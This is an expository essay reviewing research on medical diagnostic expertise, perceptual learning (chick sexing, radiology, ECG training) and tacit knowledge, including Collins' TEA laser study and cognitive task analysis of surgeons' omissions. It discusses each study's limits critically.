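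Beginners seem to use enabling conditions least. In a 1987 study by Hobus and others, family doctors briefly saw a patient's chart, photograph and main complaint, then gave a first diagnosis. Over 32 cases, experienced doctors were right almost 40% of the time and new doctors 27%. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the chart and photograph for some of the cases. Without them, experienced doctors made about half as many correct diagnoses, while new doctors did only slightly worse. The new doctors had evidently gained little from the background information when they had it.

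They could have lacked the knowledge, or had it and not used it. Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998), in *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise*, tried to find out which by asking 90 people to describe a series of diseases. Half described a typical patient with each disease and half described its clinical picture, a phrase that does not draw attention to the patient's background. Custers and colleagues counted the enabling conditions, such as age, sex and medical history, that people mentioned for 17 of the diseases.

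| Enabling conditions per disease | Typical patient | Clinical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-year students | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sixth-year students | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Interns (trainee family doctors) | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Family doctors | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Sixth-year students and interns knew a good deal about who gets each disease, but they tended to mention it only when the question was about a patient. For these groups, rewording the question at least doubled the number of enabling conditions they mentioned. It did little for fourth-year students, who had almost no experience with patients. A prompt can apparently bring out knowledge that a trainee already has but does not think to use. This study did not test whether such a prompt would also have improved the new doctors' diagnoses.

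Fourth-year students mentioned the biological fault an average of 1.8 times per disease, compared with 0.6 times for family doctors, as one would expect if doctors rarely need to spell out the biology.

Custers and colleagues also asked everyone except the fourth-year students how many patients they had seen with each disease. For 16 of the 17 diseases, people who had seen more patients mentioned more enabling conditions, but the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of .17. For shingles, the correlation was slightly negative.

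When the researchers added up all 17 diseases, the relationship was much clearer among sixth-year students, with those who had seen more patients mentioning more enabling conditions (r = .63). The correlation was only .10 among interns and .01 among family doctors. Doctors may learn most of what there is to learn about who gets a disease from their first few patients with it. The questionnaire could also have hidden a relationship among the family doctors, because it recorded anyone who had seen more than 20 patients with a disease as having seen 20.

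A third analysis compared diseases instead of people. Each group tended to mention more enabling conditions for the diseases it saw more often, with correlations of .44 for sixth-year students, .50 for interns and .35 for family doctors. Only the interns' result was statistically significant by the usual standard. Lectures and textbooks may also give common diseases more attention, which could produce the same pattern. Fourth-year students, who had seen almost no patients, could have helped test this explanation, but Custers and colleagues left them out of this analysis.

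The evidence that experience with patients builds this part of the script is therefore reasonably good for students near the end of their training but limited for established doctors. It also comes from a single round of interviews. A study that followed the same students as they saw their first patients would be a better test.

### Diagnosis by similarity

A doctor can also recognise a disease because the patient looks like one the doctor has seen before. The psychologist Lee Brooks argued that people classify things by their resemblance to particular examples as much as by general rules. Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen tested this on first-year medical students in a 1988 experiment that Schmidt and Boshuizen describe.

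The students learned rules for diagnosing six skin diseases and practised on 24 slides, with feedback. Some slides in the later test were ambiguous. One showed lichen planus, an itchy rash, on a wrist, where it could be mistaken for contact dermatitis, a reaction to something the skin has touched. Some students had practised on a similar-looking case of lichen planus on a wrist, and others on a similar-looking case of contact dermatitis in the same place. The location was irrelevant under the rules, which the students had in front of them during the test.

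Students diagnosed the test slide correctly 94% of the time if they had seen a lookalike with the same disease, but only 38% of the time if the lookalike had a different disease. A single earlier slide could mislead students even when they had the correct rules in front of them, and its influence was still apparent a week later. Schmidt and Boshuizen report no score for students who had seen neither lookalike, so these figures don't show whether relying on similarity helps overall. That must depend on how often patients who look alike have the same disease.

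The result also complicates Schmidt and Boshuizen's stages, which place memories of individual patients at the end of a doctor's development. These students were in their first year and had seen only a few dozen slides. Beginners seem to rely on similarity as soon as they have any examples to compare. Experienced doctors have many more examples, so they are more likely to remember one that fits.

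### Telling novices to use both methods

Medical teachers have traditionally told students to examine all the features of a case before considering a diagnosis, so that they don't fix on their first idea. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999), in *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*, tested this advice on psychology undergraduates who were learning to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Each disorder has typical features on an ECG. In right bundle branch block, for example, the signal reaches the right side of the heart late, so the main spike is wider than normal and, in two of the 12 views, has two peaks that students learn to call rabbit ears.

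One group listed the features of an ECG first and then used rules to reach a diagnosis. The other tried to work out the diagnosis first and then looked for features to support it. The diagnosis-first group was right 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the features-first group. However, the features-first group had to give up the ECG before making a diagnosis, which was an obvious disadvantage. When Norman and colleagues let that group keep the ECG in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 62% against 49% but was still significant.

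Students who start with a diagnosis and then check the features are combining two methods. To separate the methods, Tavinder Ark, Brooks and Kevin Eva trained 48 psychology undergraduates to recognise ten types of ECG, including normal ones (reported in Ark, 2005, *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning*). The undergraduates saw four examples of each type, practised on ten ECGs with feedback, and then took a test of 20 ECGs, half of which had appeared in the training.

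Four groups of 12 students diagnosed ECGs under different instructions. The first group had to trust their sense that an ECG looked familiar. The second had to go through a checklist of features before making a diagnosis. The third had to trust familiarity, but not "jump the gun", and also use the checklist. The fourth had the same instructions as the second, plus a hint that the practice ECGs came from the training book. After making all their diagnoses, the students who had trusted familiarity went through the ECGs again with the checklist and could change their answers.

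| Correct diagnoses | ECGs from training | New ECGs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity only | 48.3% | 34.2% | 41.3% |
| Features first | 48.3% | 35.8% | 42.1% |
| Both instructions | 67.5% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Features first, with a hint about familiarity | 64.2% | 42.5% | 53.3% |
| Familiarity, then features on a second pass | 58.3% | 42.5% | 50.4% |

Students with both instructions got about three more ECGs right out of 20 than students with only one. The gain was larger for ECGs they had already seen, but they also did better on new ones. Ark, Brooks and Eva compare these students' accuracy to that of second-year residents, though the task had only ten possible answers. The students still misdiagnosed nearly half of the ECGs.

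The features-first group may have done badly because they ticked more features that were not there, an average of 2.2 per ECG compared with 0.9 for the group with both instructions. The two groups found about the same number of features that pointed to the right diagnosis. A student with a tentative diagnosis has some idea of what to look for and can ignore the rest of the checklist.

Another of Ark's experiments suggests that false features are only part of the problem. All the students started with the checklist, and some then listed the possible diagnoses and argued for and against each one. These students ticked more false features than those who used only the checklist, but they were right more often (49% against 38%). Another group ranked the features by how obvious they were instead, and scored 42%, not reliably better than with the checklist alone. Organising the evidence around possible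 diagnoses seems to help more than finding extra evidence or sorting it by how striking it is.

Teachers also worry that a first impression will bias what a student notices next. Students who first answered by familiarity raised their score from 41% to 50% on a second pass with the checklist, so they could still correct some of their answers. But a second look might have helped even without the checklist, and no group tried that.

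Students may naturally combine the two methods, in which case the single instructions in the first comparison would have held them back. Ark therefore gave the combined instructions to half of another 48 undergraduates and let the other half use any strategy they liked. Students with the instructions got 71% of diagnoses right, compared with 61% for those without them. So the combined instructions did help, although by less than the first comparison suggested.

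In the same experiment, half of the students learned each disorder by comparing it with a normal ECG and with the disorder people most often confuse it with. They also scored 71%, against 61% for students who learned the disorders one at a time. Students who had both the comparisons and the combined instructions did best, at 78%, and students with neither scored 57%. On new ECGs, those with both were right 71% of the time, and the other three groups 44% to 49% of the time. Ark added that last analysis afterwards, and each group had only 12 people. Teaching with comparisons also took about ten minutes longer.

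Scores were not reliably lower a week later, but the students with combined instructions received them again for that test. The experiment shows that they could still benefit from the instructions, but not that they had adopted the method. Ark's statistical tests compared the groups using the variation between individual answers. Using the variation between people would have been stricter, so the differences may be less certain than the tests imply. The differences are in the same direction as those in the 1999 study, but the same research group at McMaster University in Canada produced both studies.

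A gain of 10 to 15 percentage points is large for an instruction that takes a few seconds to read, but an instruction to trust familiarity helps only someone who has cases to compare. In the first experiment with combined instructions, the students had already studied 40 labelled ECGs, and they were told to use what they had seen.

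## Learning to see what experts see

The 40 labelled ECGs gave those students cases to remember, and may also have changed what they could see. A physics student has to infer that no outside force acts, whereas a broken bone is visible on an X-ray. Even so, a beginner can look at the break without noticing it. People who study many examples start to notice such details, and psychologists call this perceptual learning. *Perceptual Learning* (Goldstone, 1998) defines it as a fairly long-lasting change in the perceptual system that comes from experience and helps a person respond to their surroundings.

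### What changes with practice

People learn to attend to the properties that matter for a task. In one of Goldstone's experiments, participants learned to sort squares that varied in two ways, only one of which determined the category. Afterwards they were better at telling apart squares that differed in that way. This shift of attention is partly involuntary. When people have spent a long time searching for a particular letter, it still draws their attention after the task changes and they are supposed to ignore it.

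People can also learn to distinguish things that once looked or sounded the same to them. Parents learn to tell their identical twins apart, and Japanese speakers can learn to hear the difference between "r" and "l", a contrast their own language does not use. The training that worked for Japanese speakers used real words, many speakers and immediate feedback. More variety in training usually slows learning, but people then do better with new examples.

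Practice can also join parts into a single unit, much as a chess player comes to see a castled king and its pawns as one chunk. In one experiment, people searched for a shape they could tell from the others only by a combination of three line segments. Their searches sped up greatly over 20 sessions, as if they had stopped checking the segments one by one. But practice doesn't have this effect on every combination. In a classic study, people searching for a particular colour and shape together showed essentially no such improvement after 1,664 attempts.

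### A minute of instruction on chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, because feeding the males wastes money, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb take a month to appear. In the late 1920s, people in Japan worked out how to tell the sexes apart by a pinhead-sized bead inside the vent, the opening under a chick's tail. A professional sexer squeezes the vent open, looks at the bead for about half a second and puts the chick in one of two trays.

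In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) investigated what professional chick sexers see. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 photographs, on and off, for almost two decades. He and Shiffrar then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. This cue is convenient because a bulge is recognizable from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and curvature change with the viewpoint.

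Students and academics who knew nothing about chicks judged the 18 photographs, nine of each sex. One group then spent about a minute reading instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or just above them. According to the instructions, a male would look round there, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female would look flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. The group then judged the same photographs again in a different order. Five professionals with 18 to 36 years of full-time experience also judged them.

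| Correct answers | All 18 photographs | Weighted by how common each type of chick is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Another 16 novices took the test twice without instructions and went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look at the photographs does not explain the gain.

Biederman and Shiffrar thought the pattern of mistakes was more important than the scores. They worked out how often each group got each of the 18 photographs right, then correlated the novices' results with the professionals'. The correlation was only .21 before the instructions and .82 afterwards, which means that the novices now found the same photographs hard as the professionals did. That is good evidence that the professionals were relying largely on the shape of the bead, at least in these photographs.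 If they had been using something else, a rule about shape would probably not have led novices to make the same mistakes.

The comparison of scores is much less impressive than it looks. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate the different types of chick, so they heavily over-represented rare and difficult types. None of the professionals had seen a picture of a chick's vent before. They normally change the pressure of their fingers to make a doubtful bead swell and shrink, which they can't do with a photograph. In at least one case, the camera angle made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong.

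Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out their rule from the same 18 photographs that they used in the test. They did not try it on new photographs, which it may fit less well. The novices did not handle live chicks, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that these novices could have matched professionals on the job.

The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy at work after an average of 2.4 months, and eventually about 99.4%, at nearly 1,000 chicks an hour. These claims are credible because hatcheries paid by the number of chicks sorted correctly and so kept careful records. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. Someone who was right 90% of the time, about the instructed novices' weighted score, would have lost $2.60 on every hundred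 chicks.

Goldstone considers it an open question whether the instructions changed what the novices could see. They could already tell round shapes from pointed ones, so they may have learned from the sheet only where to look and which shape meant "male". In that case they borrowed a rule without any perceptual learning. Words do not always help even that much. In a study of beer drinkers that Goldstone describes, practice at tasting made people better at telling beers apart, but more experience with the vocabulary of beer flavours did not.

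### Learning hip fractures from examples

In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) gave novices examples but no rules. About 140 people, mostly undergraduates, looked at hip X-rays one at a time and decided whether each showed a fracture. Half of the X-rays did. Learners were told whether they were right, and after a mistake they saw the X-ray again with arrows pointing to any fracture.

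The training had six versions, each with between 200 and 1,280 views of an X-ray and a final test on new images. Five radiologists, with an average of 8.5 years' experience, and five residents (doctors training to be radiologists) took a test without the training. In the two versions that started with a test, the novices initially scored 55.9%, barely better than guessing.

The average novice never reached the residents' level. Some of the same researchers returned to these results in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), which reports that novices averaged about 90% after the longest training, compared with 94% for the experts. That is a lot of progress for two sessions, but novices still made about five mistakes for every three by an expert.

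The five best novices in the longest version did better than the experts. To avoid rewarding luck, Chen and colleagues picked the top five using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half. They estimated that learners like these would match the residents after 1,037 images, or 48 minutes, and the radiologists after 1,121 images, or 52 minutes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that learners could match a radiologist after 52 minutes of training by drawing a straight line between the results of people who had seen 640 images in one session and people who had seen 1,280 over two days. They did not observe anyone doing so. Their training times also match the number of images multiplied by 2.77 seconds, the average time a learner took to read one, so the times seem to leave out feedback.

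Comparing the best five novices with radiologists is also debatable. Chen and colleagues argue that radiologists are a select group too, but hospitals do not select them for how well they see. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) points out that applicants usually get in on academic records, letters of recommendation and a short interview. Rank is therefore a poor guide to skill at any single visual task. In one study the paper describes, a first-year resident beat a chest specialist at spotting small lumps in lung scans. So a talented novice can match five radiologists on one yes-or-no question, but this is little evidence that the novice could do the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes noticing things nobody asked about.

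### Harder pictures

Lung tumours are much harder to learn to spot than hip fractures. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained 60 novices for four days. On each trial, they saw a healthy chest X-ray beside one with a tumour, chose the one with the tumour and clicked where they thought the tumour was. The program then outlined it.

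Sha and colleagues measured success with d′, which compares how often people say "tumour" when there is one with how often they say it when there isn't. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 1 corresponds to about 69% correct if a person makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The novices started at about 0 and after four days scored between 0.66 and 1.01 on new X-rays, depending on the experiment. They had clearly improved, but not enough to be trusted to read patients' X-rays.

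To find out what the novices had learned, Sha and colleagues cut up the X-rays. With the tumour removed, the novices could still classify X-rays from the training above chance, but not new ones, presumably because they remembered irrelevant details of the training X-rays, such as a slightly dark rib cage. A tight square around the tumour helped only a little, but a square with four times the area, which included some surrounding tissue, was enough for them to do better than before training. The useful part of what they learned was probably the contrast between a tumour and the tissue next to it. However, only 12 people saw the larger squares.

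Marris and colleagues trained 90 novices to grade the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images, a task that even radiologists find difficult. The scale ran from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe). After four sessions and 400 practice cases, the novices had reduced their average error by about 0.7 of a grade, but were still about 0.45 of a grade worse than the experts. Most of the improvement came in the first session.

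They also showed another group two livers side by side and asked which was, say, the grade 3. These learners improved only about half as much, although comparing cases had helped the ECG students. The liver group had practised choosing between two livers but had to grade a single liver on the test. They had also seen only half as many images of each liver.

In Salava and Salmela (2022), *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, medical students' accuracy at picking out a named skin disease from four photographs rose from 66% to 94%. But the students were taking a dermatology course at the same time, and no group took the course without the modules. Only 18 of the 39 students finished all six tests, and those who dropped out may have been learning less. The course and the modules together worked well for the students who kept going.

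### The first half-second

Experienced radiologists can often sense that an image is abnormal before they have time to search it. Researchers call this first impression the gist. In an early experiment, radiologists saw a chest X-ray for a fifth of a second and correctly judged whether it was abnormal 70% of the time. In later studies, radiologists did better than chance on mammograms shown for a quarter or half of a second.

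Radiologists can pick up some signs of cancer without seeing a tumour. Waite and colleagues describe experiments in which radiologists did better than chance at judging whether a woman had cancer in one breast when they saw only the other, healthy one. In another study, they did better than chance at distinguishing normal mammograms of women who later developed cancer from those of women who did not.

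There are two main explanations. Radiologists may compare the image with a mental picture of a normal one, and the mismatch would also show them where to look. Or they may take in general properties of the whole image, which would reveal that something is wrong but not where. The results from healthy breasts fit the second explanation better, because those images contain no tumour to locate.

It is less clear that the gist helps radiologists find anything. In an experiment that Waite and colleagues discuss, people searched chest X-rays through a small window that followed their gaze. Radiologists did equally well whether or not they had first seen the whole image for a quarter of a second, and novices did worse after seeing it. The theory also has difficulty with modern scans, since a CT scan can consist of hundreds of slices, too many to see in one glimpse.

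Novices can acquire some of this ability quickly. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) trained 20 undergraduates to recognise normal skin tissue and four kinds of disease under a microscope. Training took about 45 minutes on average. The students then saw each image for half a second, followed by a scrambled picture to stop them from studying the afterimage.

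Their d′ for telling normal from abnormal tissue was 1.06, or roughly 70% correct, and it was almost the same for images they had never seen (1.03). They did better than chance even when they said they were guessing (d′ of 0.68). When they correctly called an image abnormal, they also named the right kind of disease 35% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

DiGirolamo and colleagues treat the correct guesses as a sign of unconscious knowledge. They may be right, but people may also say "guess" when they have a weak hunch and know it. The students also took no test before training, so some of the ability could have been there from the start. They are compared with pathologists in an earlier study, but no pathologist took this test. Still, a useful first impression does not seem to require years of experience, at least for this kind of image.

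Students who needed fewer examples to learn what normal tissue looks like were better at spotting abnormal tissue in cases where they said they knew the answer. This fits the idea that people compare an image with a mental picture of a normal one. It could also mean that some students were better at the whole task.

### When a rule is enough

The chick novices got only a rule, and the hip novices got only practice. None of these studies compared the two methods on the same pictures with the same amount of time. The best available test is another experiment by Marris and colleagues, which compared examples alone with examples plus the experts' rules.

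Radiologists named three features they used to grade livers: how bright the tissue was, how clear the white lines around the blood vessels were, and whether the lower part of the liver looked darker than the upper part. Two hundred novices then practised on 90 livers. Half of them received feedback that included arrows, circles and short descriptions of these features. Some also learned the features one at a time, starting with an easier version of the task.

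Neither change made a significant difference. Across all the groups, novices ended up 1.45 grades away from the correct answer on average, compared with 0.75 for the experts.

The wording of the rules suggests one reason. In grade 3, for example, the lines around the vessels are less bright than in grade 2. A novice can't apply that rule without knowing how bright the lines are in grade 2, and the only way to find out is to look at some livers. A novice can use "round like a watermelon" without such practice, because everyone has seen a watermelon.

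When Marris and colleagues questioned the experts further, they found that besides checking three features, the experts reasoned about how the machine had produced each image. An expert might notice from the blood vessels that the gain, which controls how strongly the machine amplifies the signal, had been too high. That would affect which other features the expert considered and what those features meant. Even if the experts could put their rules into words, a complete set would have to cover all these cases.

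Pointing things out does help in simpler tasks. Marris and colleagues cite studies in which marking the right place improved training on appendicitis and breast lesions, where learners had to find or inspect a single target. The novices in the hip study were not learning purely from examples, because they also saw arrows, which may have helped in the same way.

A written rule is therefore most useful when one cue carries most of the information and a novice can see it once they know where to look. Biederman and Shiffrar gave a second example, drawings of seven tanks that a reader can sort after reading one sentence: those with a completely rounded back to the turret belonged to the Warsaw Pact, and the others to NATO countries.

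If the answer depends on many cues, or on small differences in degree, a novice needs examples with feedback. This is inferred from different tasks, and the liver experiment could have failed for other reasons, such as too little practice. But the conclusion agrees with the ECG experiments, in which students did best when they used both a list of features and their memory of earlier cases.

Someone judging an expert's or an AI's work can check a rule such as "look for a bulge here" against the picture, just as a chess beginner can check that a pawn is isolated. If the explanation is that the lines look "less bright than usual", they can find the lines but won't know how bright they usually are.

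### New images, later tests and rare cases

Most of these skills carried over to new images of the same kind. The hip, lung, liver, skin and tissue studies all included pictures that the learners had not seen in training. Researchers can also reuse training pictures to some extent. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between showing 640 different X-rays and showing 320 of them twice. Sha and colleagues found that learners did similarly on new images whether they trained with 30 pairs of X-rays or 60, as long as total practice was the same.

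Transferring a skill to a different task is harder. Chen and colleagues expected only part of the training on hips to help with other bones. They had also flipped every left hip to look like a right one, which removed a source of variation that learners would meet in a hospital.

Little is known about how long the improvement lasts. The hip, lung, liver and tissue studies all gave their final tests at the end of training. Salava and Salmela cite a study in which residents improved at judging from ultrasound how well the heart pumps, but had lost the gain six months later. One result doesn't show that such skills always fade, and chick sexers keep theirs by using them all day. A novice who trains once and then seldom uses the skill will probably need a refresher.

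Rare cases take the longest to learn because people seldom come across them. The chick sexers needed less than a year to reach their best accuracy on ordinary birds, but several more years to learn all the unusual types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested collecting photographs of the rare types in an album, with the important features marked, so that trainees could compare them without waiting for such chicks to hatch.

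But too many difficult cases may hinder learning. In one version of the hip study, novices practised only on X-rays that earlier learners had found difficult. They did worse on the final test than people who had seen a random selection, despite having more practice. Chen and colleagues think the difficult X-rays gave the novices a misleading idea of what hips usually look like. But the group given difficult X-rays saw only 62 images, four times each, while the other group saw 200 different ones, so a lack of variety could partly explain the result.

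Ransom and Goldstone (2024), in their encyclopedia entry *Perceptual Learning*, recommend starting with easy examples and moving to harder ones, which would give learners a sense of the ordinary cases first. But the order may not always matter. Salava and Salmela mention a study of skin tumours in which easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training worked equally well.

Some cases may be too subtle for short training of any kind. After four days, the lung novices said "tumour" for 66% of the most obvious tumours in new X-rays, but only 41% of the faintest. They also said it for 41% of the healthy X-rays, so they did no better than chance at telling the faintest tumours from healthy lungs.

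False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where most images are normal. Suppose these novices read 1,000 X-rays, of which ten showed a tumour. At the same rates, they would find between four and seven of the tumours and wrongly flag 406 healthy people. They would probably flag fewer X-rays if they knew how rare tumours were, but then they would miss more tumours.

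## What experts leave out and what listeners think they understood

The chick sexer Heimer Carlson could circle the important part of each photograph, but Biederman and Shiffrar still had to work out themselves what the shapes there meant. Even a willing expert may leave out the most useful part of an explanation, and a listener who has never done the work may not notice that anything is missing.

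### Knowing more than one can tell

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but they can't describe the friend well enough for someone else to do it. Polanyi acknowledged that witnesses can convey more of a face to the police by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But he pointed out that the witnesses knew the face before they saw the pictures, and still couldn't say how they matched a remembered nose to a printed one.

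Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how scientists pass it on, defined it more broadly as knowledge and abilities that scientists can share in person but that nobody has set out, or that nobody could set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions (Collins, 2001). A listener can ask about a step the expert hasn't mentioned, but asking won't help if the expert has no words for it.

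In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, think it's too obvious to mention, or don't know what the listener lacks.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side they are falling to, and more sharply the slower they are going. A beginner can memorise this rule and still fall off, because nobody can apply it fast enough by thinking about it.

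Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. For example, a cyclist in city traffic has to know what drivers there expect and which rules everyone ignores. These customs keep changing, so the cyclist has to learn them by riding among other people. Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins places such knowledge in society and regards individuals as parasites on it.

### Building a laser from written instructions

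Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser (short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"). It was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Because a laser either works or doesn't, it was also a clear test of whether knowledge had been passed on. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

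Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visiting or phoning a laboratory that had one, or after someone moved from one laboratory to another. Many failed even after a visit and had to go back.

Collins later described one of the problems in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench. The wire was then so long that its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, kept the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

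Scientists at the laboratories with working lasers could not have supplied complete instructions, because they didn't fully understand the device. One researcher told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Visitors could therefore copy a feature that mattered without anyone knowing it mattered.

Some of the instructions were also too strict. One design needed electrodes with a special curved profile, and the laboratory that supplied the equations for the curve gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But a British group filed theirs roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratory that couldn't make the electrodes could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

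The scientists held back information because they were competing. They told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. So the study is good evidence that written instructions can fail, but weaker evidence that the necessary knowledge could not have been put into words. Someone could have written "keep the wire short" as soon as they knew it mattered. A later article did give scale drawings and part numbers. The first laboratory that tried to follow it still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances, and Collins published before he knew whether that attempt succeeded.

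An editorial in Nature describes an omission that probably wasn't due to secrecy. Western researchers trying to reproduce a Russian group's results knew they had to grease a thread, but they struggled for years with different lubricants. Eventually they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He may never have thought of this as part of the method.

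### Why practised steps drop out

A learner driver approaching a corner has to think separately about the clutch, the gear lever and the mirror. With practice, these steps merge into the single act of slowing down for the corner, which takes almost no attention and frees working memory for other things. Psychologists call this automaticity. It also makes experienced drivers worse at describing what they did, because people can report what they were paying attention to much more easily than what they weren't.

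Decisions are probably harder to report than actions. A surgeon describing an operation can picture their hands and list the movements, but they have nothing to picture when the decision was to leave something alone.

Chunks and encapsulated concepts also shorten explanations. When an internist writes "septic", a colleague can fill in the causes, but a beginner can't.

### Counting the missing steps

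Researchers measure these omissions using cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for finding out how people think during skilled work. Most involve a structured interview. The interviewer might ask an expert to describe one real case in order, and at each decision ask what the expert had noticed and where a beginner would have gone wrong. Researchers turn the answers into a list of steps for other experts to check. Militello (2026) describes a simplified version from 1998, designed for people who have not studied cognitive psychology.

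*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how much three experts left out when they taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a 46-step list they had drawn up with help from three other surgeons.

| Type of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
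|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts mentioned about half of the actions, but they explained how to perform only 13% of them. A student could have learned from the lesson that a surgeon makes a cut, but not how to make it.

The same three experts then had structured interviews. They described 44% of the steps on average before the interviewer prompted them, and reached 66% with prompting. Some of the remaining third may not have been omissions, since surgeons can disagree about how to do an operation and the list came partly from other people. Three experts are also too few for the percentages to be precise.

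*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) found a similar gap when trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary tube into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Those who had instruments and visual aids in front of them gave fuller descriptions. A structured interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but only one surgeon was interviewed, and that surgeon might simply have been good at explaining.

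The extra steps seem to help learners. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which training based on these methods had an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 81st percentile. But a team that interviews experts for weeks is also likely to plan the teaching well, which may account for part of the benefit.

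Interviewers can also discover things that no textbook contains. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. When the researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses described signs of infection, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs seen in adults.

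### Experts who misjudge beginners

An expert who remembers every step still has to decide what the listener needs to hear. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take over a complex task. The most experienced people made the worst predictions, because they underestimated how difficult beginners would find it. Hinds tried several ways to correct their estimates, with little success. People with intermediate experience may be better judges, perhaps because they remember being confused.

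Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer (2001) then studied what experts say when they teach. Experts and beginners each explained an electronic wiring task to novices. The experts used more abstract and advanced statements, while the beginners used more concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better on the same task, but those taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field.

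Experts should keep some abstract principles in their explanations because a novice can use them on the next problem. But someone who has to connect a particular wire needs to know where it goes.

### How much is beyond words?

Collins argued in 1974 that every kind of knowledge rests partly on unspoken rules, some of which may be impossible to write down even in principle. A teacher can explain in a week how to solve equations. But the lesson will only work if the pupil already knows an endless list of unspoken rules, including that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, that it keeps its value from one line to the next, and that it may have a different value in the next problem.

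Even if Collins is right, a speaker doesn't have to recite the whole list, only the parts the listener lacks. Two people with the same schooling already share most of it. Misunderstandings arise when neither of them knows which unspoken rules they don't share.

Professional chick sexers often can't say how they tell a chick's sex. One recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." In *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), Horsey argued that everyone is in this position much of the time, since few people could say how they recognise a chair or a tiger. In his view, the sexers' silence isn't a sign of mysterious knowledge, because they have simply learned to do the same with something most people never look at.

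Horsey also thinks a judgement can be built from separate cues even when it feels like a single impression. In experiments by Guy Van Orden, people read a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then saw a word. They often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing, even though most adults believe they recognise written words as wholes.

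On Horsey's account, people learn such cues unconsciously, but only if they see many examples and pay attention to the right part of each one. Instruction can direct their attention, and practice then makes the judgement fast and automatic. This would explain why chick sexers need training yet end up unable to describe what they do. It also fits Britain's experience in 1940, when it urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Some enthusiasts were already very good at it but did not know how they had learned, so the training centres had to develop courses largely by trial and error.

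The chick photographs support Horsey, because two outsiders found the cue. Van Orden's readers also used letters and sounds, but that doesn't prove Horsey's general claim that every expert impression breaks down into a few cues. The gist that radiologists get from a mammogram seems to come from the whole image. Finding a cue also doesn't always help novices, as the radiologists' rules for grading livers showed.

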